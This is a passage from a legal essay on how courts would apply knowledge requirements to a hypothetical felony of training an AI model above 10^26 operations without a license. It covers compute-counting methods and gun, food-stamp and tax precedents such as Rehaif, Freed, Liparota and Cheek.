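| 45% | 1.08 × 10^26 | about 130 |

The run requires a license once hardware utilization reaches about 41.8%. A team that planned for 40% would cross the threshold if it improved its software enough to reach that level, or if it stayed at 40% and added a week to the schedule.

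Developers can also get the peak speed wrong. It depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number, and the 8-bit speed is typically double the 16-bit speed. An engineer who enters the correct utilization but uses the 16-bit speed for a run that used 8-bit numbers would report half the true total.

The other method starts from the model:

> operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

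Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments in the training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working backward from the error to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count. A model with 800 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need 9.6 × 10^25 operations, about the same as the 20,000-chip run at 40% utilization.

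The second formula makes it harder for a developer to blame unexpectedly high utilization. If the model's size is fixed, higher utilization increases total compute only if the run processes more tokens. At 45% utilization, this model would process about 22.4 trillion tokens in 140 days instead of 20 trillion. Training software normally counts tokens, so a developer who claims to have misjudged utilization would also have to explain why nobody checked the count. If the team had fixed the number of tokens in advance, higher utilization would have shortened the run without increasing its total compute.

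Neither formula is exact. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, while a more detailed calculation that allows for long passages of text gives 4.06 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues reasonably call this discrepancy small, but a gap of the same proportion would raise an estimate of 9.6 × 10^25 to about 1.02 × 10^26, which would make a lawful run a felony. They describe both methods as approximations and suggest that regulators allow a margin of error.

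When a run's total compute is close to the threshold, prosecutors would have trouble proving beyond reasonable doubt that the run exceeded it, regardless of what the developer knew. If two respectable counting methods put the total on different sides of 10^26, a jury could acquit on that ground alone. Prosecutors would probably leave such runs to the licensing agency and bring criminal charges only when the total is well above the threshold, where an honest miscount is also less believable.

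### Which operations the law counts

A developer can measure its compute correctly and still get the legal total wrong, because that total depends on which operations lawmakers decide to include. After pre-training, the long first stage of training, developers may fine-tune a model on selected examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives a score. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts pre-training at 90% to 99% of total training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, so leaving out the rest made little difference then. Later methods use far more compute after pre-training. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model at this stage.

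Under California's SB 53, the compute total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has nearly the same text but refers to "other substantial modification". The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its parameters to the public. A developer can make such a change without any training, so the definition is a poor guide to which operations count toward the total.

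Other legislation draws the boundary differently. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the version of SB 1047 that California's legislature passed also covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune an already covered model, at a cost of more than $10 million "as reasonably assessed by the developer". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also applies to some models trained on a larger model's outputs, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn in *Beyond FLOPs*. A developer could therefore come under that law with a run far below 10^26 operations.

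The EU's AI Act counts computation used in activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. Its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, include among these activities the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by another AI model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models do the same. Erben and colleagues acknowledged that the recital includes synthetic data, but recommended leaving it out of the total because a developer can reuse it for other models. An engineer outside the EU could honestly assume the wrong rule, since even specialists advising the EU preferred a different one from the one in its law.

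The choice of which operations to count can matter more than any measurement error. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Someone who counted only the learning would report less than a five-hundredth of the total. Erben and colleagues would count both, since the games were useful only for training that program. Developers also often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. Doing this throughout a run can add a third to the operations the chips perform, and the short formula omits the repeated operations.

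In a hypothetical run, a laboratory spends 9.6 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.11 × 10^26. Because of a faulty report, one researcher believes that reinforcement learning took only 3 × 10^24. That would put the total at 9.9 × 10^25, just within the limit, so the researcher has made a mistake of fact and does not know that the run exceeded the threshold. A colleague has the correct figures but thinks reinforcement learning doesn't count. If the statute counts it, as California's rule does, the colleague knows every fact that puts the run over the limit and is wrong only about the law.

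*McFadden* suggests that the colleague is guilty if prosecutors can prove the other elements. So does *Morissette*, where the Court required knowledge of the facts but not necessarily of the law. The colleague could reply that a developer must knowingly conduct "a training run of more than 10^26 operations", and that nobody can know a run fits that description without knowing what counts toward the total. The argument is respectable, but it would let a developer escape conviction by misreading a definition, and I expect most courts to reject it.

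The colleague has a better argument about the meaning of the model offense, which contains no counting rule. It refers to "a training run", and one could reasonably call pre-training and reinforcement learning two runs, each under the limit. A court that agreed would have to acquit, whatever the colleague knew, because no run would have exceeded the threshold. If the court found the phrase truly ambiguous, the rule of lenity would also favor acquittal. Congress could avoid the dispute by specifying a method of counting and protecting any developer who follows it in good faith. California has recognized the difficulty by requiring its Department of Technology, when it reviews SB 53's definitions, to consider how well developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them.

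### What the developer's records would show

Justice Thomas did not expect the rule in *Staples* to make convictions very difficult. He wrote that prosecutors can use circumstantial evidence to prove knowledge, and that an owner who fires an automatic weapon learns immediately that it is automatic. No single act in a training run similarly reveals that the run has exceeded the compute threshold, so evidence of the developer's knowledge would come mostly from documents.

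There should be plenty of evidence of what the developer knew. Erben and colleagues reason that companies plan carefully before committing so much money, and estimate that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins that it was going to exceed a threshold. Investigators could look for the chip reservation, the planned number of parameters and tokens, and the utilization the team expected. Logs from the run would show what happened. They also warn that companies may keep less formal records than a regulator would want, and their estimate rests on limited public information about how companies work. A plan for 3 × 10^26 operations approved by an executive would be close to conclusive. A plan for 9.6 × 10^25 would support the defense, unless later messages showed the team had noticed the total rising.

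Some compute records would not be enough to prove that a developer knew its run exceeded the threshold. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing work in GPU-hours, meaning the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one runs. The 20,000-chip run would appear in such a log as 67.2 million GPU-hours whether utilization was 35% or 45%, so prosecutors would also need the utilization figures or the token count. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its computing power among activities. These figures show that a company tracks its compute closely, but they don't give the total used for one model.

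Outside estimates would be poor evidence that a developer knew its run exceeded the threshold. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. If an analyst estimated a run at 1.5 × 10^26 operations when the true figure was 9 × 10^25, a prosecutor who relied on that estimate would charge a developer whose run was below the threshold. Even an accurate estimate would show only what an outsider thought, not what the developer knew. An executive who read it and did nothing might be reckless, but the model offense requires knowledge.

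A statement like Kaplan's could also help prosecutors if the company that made it were charged. A developer that can tell the public which of its models used fewer than 10^26 operations evidently keeps count, and would struggle to persuade a jury that it had no idea how many the next one used. Prosecutors would still have to establish what the figure included. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, only a later clarification on social media established that Anthropic's figure covered reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training.

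A developer cannot avoid knowledge by switching off the compute counter, because federal courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. A run may also cross the threshold midway, as the example does after about 130 days at 45% utilization. Anyone in charge who learns the total and lets the training continue without a license knows from then on that the run has exceeded the threshold.

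## Knowing that no license was held

A developer can know that its run is over the threshold but still think the run is legal because it believes it has a license. Two Supreme Court decisions about weapons, one involving a student whose visa had ended and the other involving hand grenades, support different answers on whether that belief is a defense.

### The student at the shooting range

Hamid Rehaif, a citizen of the United Arab Emirates, came to Florida in 2013 on a student visa. He failed nearly all his courses, and the university dismissed him in late 2014. It told him that he would lose his immigration status unless he transferred to another university or left the country, and he did neither. Several months later, he rented two guns at a shooting range and bought a box of ammunition, as Foster recounts in *What You Don't Know Can't Hurt You* (2019).

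Federal law bars nine groups of people from having guns, including convicted felons and foreigners who are in the country unlawfully. At the time, a separate section set a maximum of ten years in prison for anyone who "knowingly violates" the ban. Rehaif disputed that he had known his presence was unlawful, but the trial judge told the jurors the government did not have to prove he knew. They convicted him, and he received 18 months in prison. The appeals court upheld the conviction, partly because it saw "little room" for people to reasonably mistake facts about themselves.

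In *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. Justice Breyer wrote that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew both that he had a gun and that he belonged to a group barred from having one. Everyone agreed that "knowingly" covered possession of the gun. The statute mentions the person's status before it mentions possession, so Breyer saw no basis for applying "knowingly" to possession but not to status. He also relied on the presumption from *X-Citement Video*, since target practice is legal for most people and only Rehaif's status made it a crime.

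Breyer gave examples of people who might not know their own status, such as an immigrant brought into the country unlawfully as a small child, or a person who received only probation and did not realize that the crime was punishable by more than a year in prison, which triggers the gun ban. In one earlier case, a judge had repeatedly and wrongly told a defendant that he would leave the courtroom without a felony conviction.

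Under the model offense, a missing license turns a legal training run into a felony, just as Rehaif's immigration status made his gun possession a felony. Both offenses carry a maximum sentence of ten years, which Breyer called "harsh". But prosecutors would point to Breyer's remark that having a gun can be innocent, "assuming compliance with ordinary licensing requirements". They could argue that he was protecting people who held the required licenses. The remark is too brief to settle much, and a team that believes its license is valid also believes it is complying.

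Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, dissented. He thought the majority had made Rehaif look more sympathetic than he was. After his dismissal, Rehaif spent 53 days at a hotel, checking out every morning and checking back in every evening. He always demanded a room on the eighth floor facing the airport, and he paid more than $11,000 in cash. A hotel employee told the FBI that he claimed to have weapons in his room.

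Alito also objected that every federal appeals court to consider the question had ruled the other way, and that the Court had never before inferred that defendants must know their own status. A gun seller can be guilty for having "reasonable cause" to believe that the buyer is barred, so he found it odd that the buyer, who should know more about himself, would have less reason to check. He also argued that some of the nine groups have such complicated legal definitions that requiring people to understand them could let dangerous people escape conviction.

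Whether a developer holds a license is also a fact about the developer itself, so prosecutors might revive the argument about status. Judge Phillips answered that argument in 1995, in a partial dissent in *United States v. Langley*. He could see only one general difference between a person's criminal record and facts such as whether a gun is a machine gun: the record is part of the defendant's own history. He did not think this difference justified a different rule, and the Supreme Court later reached the same result in *Rehaif*.

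Alito's most useful example for AI licensing is a failing student who never looks at his grades and refuses to open letters from his college. The student has good reason to think his visa is no longer valid, but Alito argued that he does not know it. A company could similarly leave letters from the licensing agency unopened. However, the rule on deliberate ignorance, which Alito explained for the Court in 2011, would probably cover executives who expected a refusal and left the letter sealed to avoid finding out, though it would not cover executives whose mailroom lost the letter.

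He also asked why, if Congress wanted to require some mental state about the defendant's status, it must have wanted knowledge instead of recklessness or negligence. The same question would be sensible when drafting an AI statute, because Congress could require knowledge of the size of the training run but only recklessness about the lack of a license.

### When a mistake about the law is a defense

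The government also argued in *Rehaif* that whether someone is in the country unlawfully is a legal question, and that ignorance of the law is no excuse. Breyer replied that this rule normally applies to people who know what they are doing but have not heard of the statute that forbids it. It does not normally apply to someone who misunderstands "the legal effect of some collateral matter" and therefore lacks the knowledge that the crime requires. A collateral legal question is one answered by a rule other than the one that makes the conduct a crime.

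Bigamy is the classic example, as Riordan and Sampsell-Jones explain in a *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, a request for the Supreme Court to hear a case. A man who remarries because he wrongly believes his divorce was valid has a defense, since his mistake is about divorce law, but a man who knows he is still married and thinks the law allows two wives does not.

Under the model offense, a developer that is mistaken about whether its license is still in force resembles the man with the invalid divorce. A founder who has never heard of AI licensing is closer to the man who thinks bigamy is legal, although the words "required by this Act" complicate that comparison. It should not matter much that the rules on licenses would probably be in the same Act as the crime, though prosecutors might argue that this means no licensing mistake is collateral. In *Liparota*, the rules on using food stamps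 came from the same statute as the crime and from its regulations, and the Court in *Rehaif* treated *Liparota* as an example of the same principle.

Riordan and Sampsell-Jones represented Melvyn Gear, an Australian who ran a solar business in Hawaii. His former wife had shipped him a gun safe with a rifle inside, and federal law bars most people on nonimmigrant visas from having guns. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that prosecutors could prove his knowledge by showing either that he knew his visa was classified as a nonimmigrant visa or that he knew it had the features that made it one. One judge wrote that requiring knowledge of the classification would make many such cases "nearly impossible" to prove.

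The Second Circuit had taken a stricter view in *Balde*. It said the defendant had to know that his presence was illegal, and that knowing the facts that made it illegal was not enough.

The First Circuit, which covers much of New England, sided with prosecutors in *United States v. Minor* (2023). Maine had charged Willie Minor with domestic violence assault. His lawyer negotiated a plea to simple assault, and the state deleted the charge's reference to a family member. Federal law still barred him from having a gun, because the ban depends on the use of force and the relationship to the victim, not on the name of the offense. The court held that Minor only had to know the features of his offense that brought it within the federal definition.

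At Minor's next trial, the judge barred his former lawyer from testifying that the lawyer had expected Minor to keep his gun rights. The First Circuit affirmed the conviction in January 2026, and Pickett (2026), in another *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, asked the Supreme Court to review it. Both petitions come from defense lawyers, who have reason to make the disagreement look as wide as possible. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the groups of people barred from having guns. The lawyer's excluded testimony was also partly about whether Minor thought he could have a gun, which is closer to ignorance of the ban than to a mistake about his status.

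Under the Second Circuit's approach, prosecutors would have to prove that an AI developer knew it had no valid license. Under the approach of the First and Ninth Circuits, they might need to prove only that the developer knew the facts that left it without one, even if it misunderstood their legal effect.

### Grenades or ordinary business

Prosecutors would prefer to rely on *United States v. Freed* (1971) rather than *Rehaif*. In *Freed*, a hand grenade case, the Court did not require knowledge that the weapons were unregistered. The trial judge had dismissed the charges, partly because the indictment did not allege a guilty state of mind, but the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Douglas relied on the obvious danger of grenades and on earlier cases about selling narcotics and shipping mislabeled drugs.

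Justice Brennan reached the same result for different reasons. He divided the crime into three elements: the defendants possessed certain items, the items were grenades, and the grenades were unregistered. Prosecutors had to prove that the defendants knew of the first two. He accepted that a mistake about registration, a collateral legal question, could be a defense if Congress wanted it to be. But he concluded that Congress had not required any mental state for registration, partly because regulation of such weapons is so likely that "anyone must be presumed to be aware of it".

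*Freed* fits the model offense closely. A developer would have to know that its run was over 10^26 operations, just as Freed had to know that he had grenades, but it would not have to know that the license was missing. Prosecutors could add that a developer can check for a license more easily than Freed could check for registration. Under the grenade statute, only the person transferring a weapon could register it, not the person receiving it. An AI company applies for its own license and can call the agency before it starts a run. If large models could help people build weapons or attack computer networks, any company training one should expect the government to regulate it.

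The defense would answer that grenades have almost no ordinary private use. In *United States v. Gamblin* (1997), the Tenth Circuit noted that *Staples* had distinguished grenades from guns because grenades have a "quasi-suspect character" and no tradition of lawful ownership. AI companies train large models openly and sell access to schools and businesses. Legislators who passed a licensing law would also expect the government to approve many of these runs. The defense would therefore argue that an unlicensed run is more like operating a business with an expired permit than possessing grenades.

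Even if training runs put people on notice of regulation, that mostly helps prosecutors against a developer who never checked the rules. A company that obtained a license and then lost it because a letter went missing had already acted on that notice. It could know that the government regulates large runs without knowing that its own license had ended.

The length of the sentence helps the defense less than it may seem to. Breyer repeated in *Rehaif* that public-welfare offenses typically carry minor penalties. But *Freed* involved the same firearms law as *Staples*, with the same ten-year maximum, and Douglas's opinion did not discuss the sentence.

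The model offense contains the word "knowingly", which the grenade statute in *Freed* did not. In *Rehaif*, Breyer wrote that the presumption in favor of knowledge has "equal or greater force" when Congress includes such a word. A court would therefore probably follow *Rehaif* and require proof that the developer knew it had no license, even if the court thought frontier training was dangerous. If Congress left out "knowingly", the comparison with grenades would matter much more, and the outcome would be hard to predict. Prosecutors could still use *Freed*, because the *Rehaif* majority did not mention it and Alito cited it only to show that the Constitution allows some strict-liability crimes.

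### Lapsed, borrowed and misread licenses

The table covers cases in which *Rehaif* applies, the developer's belief is sincere and the run lacked a license. Under *Freed*, none of these mistakes would be a defense. The last two columns show whether each would probably be a defense under the Second Circuit's approach, which requires knowledge of the legal status, and under the First and Ninth Circuits' approach, where knowledge of the underlying facts can be enough.

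| Mistake | Type | Must know legal status | Knowing the facts is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency revoked the license, but its letter never arrived. | Fact | Yes | Yes |
| The developer knew it had applied late but thought the application kept the old license in force. | Collateral law | Yes | No |
| A subsidiary thought its parent's license listed it by name. | Fact | Yes | Yes |
| A subsidiary knew the license named only the parent but thought it covered the whole group. | Collateral law | Yes | No |
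| Managers did not know that engineers had moved part of the run to an unlicensed data center. | Fact | Yes | Yes |
| Managers knew about the second data center but thought the license allowed it. | Collateral law | Yes | No |

Not knowing that a license has lapsed is the easiest mistake to excuse because it is often purely factual. Sometimes the developer may not need the excuse, because the license is still in force. The Administrative Procedure Act, which sets general rules for federal agencies, usually keeps a license for a continuing activity in force while the agency considers a timely renewal application. It also generally requires written notice before an agency starts proceedings to revoke a license, with exceptions for willful violations and for public safety. If the agency never sent a required notice, the revocation might be invalid. The developer would then still have a license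 and would have committed no crime, whatever it believed. But an AI licensing agency would probably claim the safety exception, and Congress could write different rules for that agency.

The developer would also need a chance to explain its mistake to the jury. Before *Rehaif*, a trial judge excluded evidence that a defendant named Russell believed he was in the country legally. The Eleventh Circuit later vacated Russell's conviction, according to Criminal Legal News' *Eleventh Circuit Vacates Firearm Conviction Based on Rehaif*. By the same reasoning, a developer should be able to show jurors its renewal application, its emails with the agency and any receipt for the fee. Those records could also hurt the developer if, for example, they included an email in which a lawyer asked "have we heard back yet?", which would suggest that the company knew the renewal was still undecided.

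The disagreement between the appeals courts matters for a subsidiary that relies on its parent's license. Its managers know which company the license names and which is running the training. Their only mistake is thinking that the license covers the subsidiary, which is much like believing that an invalid divorce was valid. Under *Rehaif*, they may have a defense, but a court following *Minor* could say that they knew every fact that made the subsidiary unlicensed. A parent can avoid the problem by listing its subsidiaries in the application, or a legislature can specify which related companies a license covers.

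A developer that misreads its license is harder to judge because much depends on how clear the license is. The closest real case is *United States v. Metcalf* (2025). Gabriel Metcalf lived across the street from an elementary school in Billings, Montana. In August 2023, while school was out, he patrolled the sidewalk with a shotgun because a former neighbor had been threatening him and his mother. Federal law bans guns within 1,000 feet of a school but exempts people with a state license if state law requires the authorities to verify that they qualify before issuing it. Montana had passed a law declaring that nearly everyone who could legally own a gun was licensed and verified for this purpose. Local police told Metcalf that he was complying with state law, but federal prosecutors charged him.

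The Ninth Circuit voted two to one to order the charge dismissed. Judge VanDyke thought the government had the better reading of the exemption and that Montana's blanket license probably did not satisfy it. But he found Metcalf's reading plausible, and no court had previously told Montanans that the license was inadequate. He relied on the rule of lenity and fair notice, and used *Rehaif*'s description of an "innocent mistake" that criminal law does not normally punish. Judge Schroeder dissented because she thought the statute was clear.

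*Metcalf* would help a developer whose license was ambiguous, especially if an official had endorsed its reading. Suppose a license covers "training at the Texas facility", and the agency's website says that licensees may use backup sites. A developer that used a second data center for part of the run would have a good argument, but one that trained in Oklahoma knowing its license said "Texas only" would not. VanDyke called the decision narrow, and the court reached it partly to avoid a constitutional question about gun rights that an AI case would not raise.

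### The company that never applied

A company can make these mistakes only if it has some reason to believe that a license exists. One that never applied, never received a license and has no licensed parent can hardly claim it thought it had one. Prosecutors could show that the agency has no application on file and ask the chief executive whether the company ever submitted one. The company could more plausibly say that it did not know it needed a license, but that is a claim about the licensing duty.

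The knowledge requirement is more likely to protect individual employees. At a large laboratory, the engineer who starts a run may never see the license and may reasonably assume that the legal department has obtained one. If the department never applied, the engineer has made a mistake of fact, even though the general counsel knows there is no license. The engineer could go to prison for that mistake if the law did not require knowledge that no license was held. Prosecutors could still charge the general counsel under such a requirement if that person helped to bring about the run, knowing how large it was and that no license covered it.

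## Knowing that a license was legally required

The founder who has never heard of the licensing law knows how big the training run was and that the company has no license, so the only defense left is ignorance of the law. Courts normally reject that defense, because otherwise people would be safer from prosecution the less they learned about the law. But lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the words "required by this Act" in the model offense create an exception.

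The rule in section 2.02(9) of the *Model Penal Code* covers ignorance or mistake about the "existence, meaning or application" of the law that determines the elements of an offense. A developer who has read the law but thinks that "training run" excludes fine-tuning is mistaken about its meaning. A nonprofit laboratory might know what the law means but wrongly think that it applies only to businesses, which is a mistake about its application. Neither mistake would normally be a defense in a state that follows the Code.

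### Food stamps in a sandwich shop

The leading case on when a criminal statute requires knowledge of the law is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Liparota v. United States* (1985). Frank Liparota co-owned a Chicago sandwich shop that was not authorized to accept food stamps, the coupons that the government gave poor households to buy groceries. In 1982, an undercover agent offered to sell him some. In three purchases, Liparota paid $800 for stamps worth $1,195. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States*, he also offered to "hustle" stamps for the agent.

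The food stamp statute punished anyone who "knowingly" acquired or possessed the stamps "in any manner not authorized by" the statute or its regulations. Liparota asked the trial judge to tell the jury that he was guilty only if he meant to break the law. The judge refused and said it was enough that he had realized what he was doing and had not acted by mistake or accident. The jury convicted him. He faced up to five years in prison but was sentenced to three hours, which the court treated as already served.

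Both sides agreed that Liparota had to know he was getting food stamps, but they disagreed about whether he had to know that the purchases were unauthorized. Justice Brennan, writing for six justices, thought that the text allowed either reading and that the legislative history did not help. He therefore relied on the presumption that a crime requires a guilty mind. He warned that under the government's reading, a family could commit a crime by shopping at a store that secretly charged food stamp users higher prices, and so could a person who received stamps in the mail by mistake and threw them away. He added that the rule of lenity favored Liparota. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction because prosecutors had to prove Liparota knew that his acquisition or possession of the stamps was unauthorized.

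Brennan denied that he was making ignorance of the law a defense, and compared the offense to knowingly receiving stolen goods. A buyer of stolen goods has a defense if he does not know they are stolen, but not if he knows and thinks buying them is legal. Likewise, Liparota could claim in his defense that he did not know his purchases were unauthorized, but not that he thought unauthorized purchases were legal.

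The comparison is imperfect because a buyer can be wrong about whether goods are stolen without being wrong about the law on receiving them. But the rules that made Liparota's purchases unauthorized also made them criminal, so someone who did not know those rules did not know the law he was accused of breaking. If courts treated the model offense the same way, the founder would have a defense, because a person who has never heard of the Act does not know that it requires authorization. A developer who knew that the run needed a license, but thought that the only penalty for not having one was a fine, would still be guilty.

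Brennan did not expect his rule to make prosecution very difficult. Prosecutors did not have to show that Liparota knew any particular regulation, and they could prove his knowledge from the circumstances. He had bought the stamps far below face value, and his brother had completed the first purchase in a back room, out of customers' sight. The government also said that the stamps were marked "nontransferable". In an AI case, similar evidence might include an order to keep the size of a training run out of email or a decision to rent chips through a shell company. A founder who trained a model openly and announced its size would leave no such evidence, and that openness would make a claim of ignorance more believable.

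Justice White, joined by Chief Justice Burger, dissented. Brennan had quoted a legal treatise about a law against "knowingly" selling a security, such as a stock or bond, without a permit. The treatise asked whether the seller had to know only that he was selling something, or also that it was a security, or also that he had no permit. White argued that even if "knowingly" covered the missing permit, a seller who knew he had none would be guilty despite not knowing he needed one. That seller is in the same position as the founder, and Brennan did not say how he would decide the seller's case.

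White thought the food stamp statute was only a shorter way of listing prohibited acts. The regulations did not allow people to buy tobacco with food stamps. If Congress had made it a crime to "knowingly" buy cigarettes with the stamps, nobody could escape conviction by claiming to have thought that cigarettes were eligible. White saw no reason for the result to change because Congress had referred to the regulations instead. He warned that the majority's logic would reach every crime defined with words like "unlawfully", and he expected the Court to find a way to distinguish *Liparota* when it disliked the result.

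### Acid and cigarettes

Prosecutors would respond to *Liparota* by citing the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp.* (1971). The company was accused of shipping sulfuric acid and another acid without writing "Corrosive Liquid" on the shipping papers, which a federal regulation required. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly violates any such regulation" with up to one year in prison. The trial judge dismissed the charge because it did not allege a knowing violation of the regulation.

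The Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Douglas wrote that a shipper who honestly thought the containers held distilled water would not be guilty, but one who knew they held acid could be guilty without knowing about the regulation. He reasoned that dangerous materials are so likely to be regulated that the law must presume people who handle them are aware of the regulation. He suggested that the Constitution might require prosecutors to prove more for regulated products such as pencils, dental floss and paper clips.

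*International Minerals* is more useful to prosecutors than *Freed* because the acid statute, unlike the grenade statute, contained the word "knowingly". In *Liparota*, Brennan distinguished both cases by saying that food stamps are not dangerous like grenades or mislabeled drugs. The founder would therefore have to persuade a court that training a frontier model is more like buying food stamps than shipping acid. That would be hard if Congress passed the licensing law because it thought such models could cause disasters.

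The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the same reasoning in *United States v. Elshenawy* (1986) to cigarettes, which are dangerous in a different way. Elsayed Elshenawy had at least 300 cases, or about 3.6 million cigarettes, in Michigan without state tax stamps. Federal law prohibited "knowingly" possessing contraband cigarettes, and a separate section defined these as more than 60,000 cigarettes without state-required tax markings. Elshenawy argued that, under *Liparota*, prosecutors had to prove he knew that Michigan taxed cigarettes and that nobody had paid the tax.

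Judge Boggs disagreed for two main reasons. In the food stamp statute, the words "not authorized" were in the same sentence as "knowingly", but in the cigarette statute the tax requirement was in a separate definition. He also thought that anyone with so many cigarettes should expect regulation. In his view, Congress meant the cigarette statute to cover only large bootlegging operations, whose members presumably knew about cigarette taxes. Congress had raised the threshold from 20,000 cigarettes to 30,000 and then to 60,000 to avoid catching casual smugglers.

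Prosecutors could similarly argue that a threshold of 10^26 operations limits the crime to large projects, and that people who run such projects should expect rules. But there was more evidence against Elshenawy than the size of his stock. He told the trial court that he had assumed something must be wrong with the cigarettes because they were so cheap. Nothing about an ordinary training run would similarly suggest that it was illegal.

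The textual part of *Elshenawy* also favors the founder, because the model offense mentions the licensing duty in the same sentence as "knowingly". Congress could remove that advantage by making it a crime to "knowingly conduct a covered training run" and defining "covered training run" in another section as any run for which the Act requires a license that the developer does not have. The laboratory with the faulty log would still have a defense under Boggs's opinion, because he said prosecutors had to show that Elshenawy knew he had more than 60,000 unstamped cigarettes.

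### Two readings of "required by this Act"

Prosecutors would say that "required by this Act" only identifies the license as an AI training license and not, for example, a building permit for the data center. On that reading, a developer who knows that it has no AI training license knows everything the sentence requires. The founder would say that the words are part of what the developer must know, so a person is guilty only if they know both that the Act requires a license and that they lack it.

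Ordinary English gives the founder some support. Told that Anna knowingly parked without the permit required by the city, most listeners would probably assume she knew she needed one. They might be less sure if told only that she knowingly parked without a permit. The founder could also argue that the words "required by this Act" must serve some further purpose, since the sentence would make sense without them. But if the Act exempted some large runs, such as those at government laboratories, the words would exclude those runs from the crime even on the prosecutors' reading.

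Federal appeals courts have disagreed about similar wording in the hazardous waste law, which punishes anyone who knowingly treats, stores or disposes of such waste without a permit. In *United States v. Johnson & Towers* (1984), the Third Circuit held that prosecutors had to prove employees knew the law required a permit, though a jury could infer this knowledge for people in responsible positions. In *United States v. Dean* (1992), the Sixth Circuit held that prosecutors did not have to prove this knowledge. The model offense has a similar structure to the waste law but includes the word "required", which gives the founder a slightly better argument than the employees had.

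The Supreme Court has since made *Liparota* look more like an exception. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), Justice Stevens wrote that "knowingly" requires only knowledge of the facts unless the statute's text "dictates a different result", and he cited *Liparota* as a case in which the text did. The founder would have to show that "required by this Act" is just as clear, although Brennan's opinion in *Liparota* found the food stamp statute ambiguous. The founder's chances are probably a little worse than even, and they would be better if the court did not regard large training runs as dangerous.

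### Why *Rehaif* does not settle the question

In *Rehaif*, the case of the student whose visa had ended, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that he knew his legal status, which was that he was in the country unlawfully. It did not hold that they must also prove he knew that people who are here unlawfully cannot have guns. The case therefore does not establish that prosecutors must prove the founder knew the law required a license.

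The Seventh Circuit in *United States v. Maez* (2020) and the Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Singh* (2020) held that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew his status, but not that he knew it barred him from having a gun. Judge Phillips drew a similar line in footnotes to his opinion in *Langley*, long before *Rehaif*. He wanted prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew about his criminal record, which he described as knowledge of "a raw fact" and not of its legal implications.

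In an AI case, having no license is like Rehaif's immigration status, and the rule that large training runs require a license is like the gun ban. The founder knew there was no license but did not know that the law required one.

However, the gun cases do not rule out the founder's defense. The gun ban has no phrase like "required by this Act" that could make knowledge of the ban part of the crime. Justice Breyer also cited *Liparota* with approval in *Rehaif*, so *Rehaif* is no reason for lower courts to think *Liparota* has lost its force.

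### What "willfully" would add

Congress could give the founder a defense by replacing "knowingly" with "willfully", but the Supreme Court has read "willfully" to require more knowledge of the law in some statutes than in others. *Bryan* is the most relevant case because it also involved a missing license. Sillasse Bryan had other people buy pistols for him in Ohio, promised them that he would file off the serial numbers, and resold the guns on Brooklyn street corners known for drug dealing. Prosecutors charged him with willfully dealing in firearms without a federal license, but they had no evidence that he knew about the licensing law.

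The Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three. Stevens wrote that prosecutors had to prove Bryan knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew about the license requirement. His use of straw buyers and his promise about the serial numbers were good evidence that he knew he was breaking the law. A founder who believed the training run was entirely legal would have a defense under this rule, unlike one who knew the run was illegal but was unsure which law it broke.

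Justice Scalia, dissenting, would have required Bryan to know that dealing in guns without a license was illegal. If knowing that he was breaking any law were enough, Scalia argued, Bryan could be guilty of unlicensed gun dealing because he knew that his car was double-parked during a sale. Scalia also thought that the rule of lenity supported his reading. In an AI case, it would be strange if a founder who had never heard of AI licenses were guilty of willfully training without one because the founder knew that the data center's generators violated an air-quality rule.

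Tax crimes require more specific knowledge than *Bryan* required. John Cheek, an airline pilot, stopped filing tax returns after 1979 and at one point claimed 60 withholding allowances, which reduced the tax taken from his pay. He had attended seminars run by a group that thought the tax system was unconstitutional, and he said he believed wages were not income. The trial judge told the jury that only a reasonable misunderstanding of the law could be a defense.

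In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was wrong. Prosecutors had to prove that Cheek knew of the specific duty he was accused of violating, and an honest misunderstanding could defeat that proof even if it was unreasonable. White, who had dissented in *Liparota*, wrote in the Court's opinion that the more unreasonable a belief is, the less likely jurors are to think the defendant really held it. But Cheek had no defense if he understood his duty and thought the tax laws were unconstitutional. A developer who thought an AI licensing law violated free speech would similarly have to challenge it in court and risk losing.

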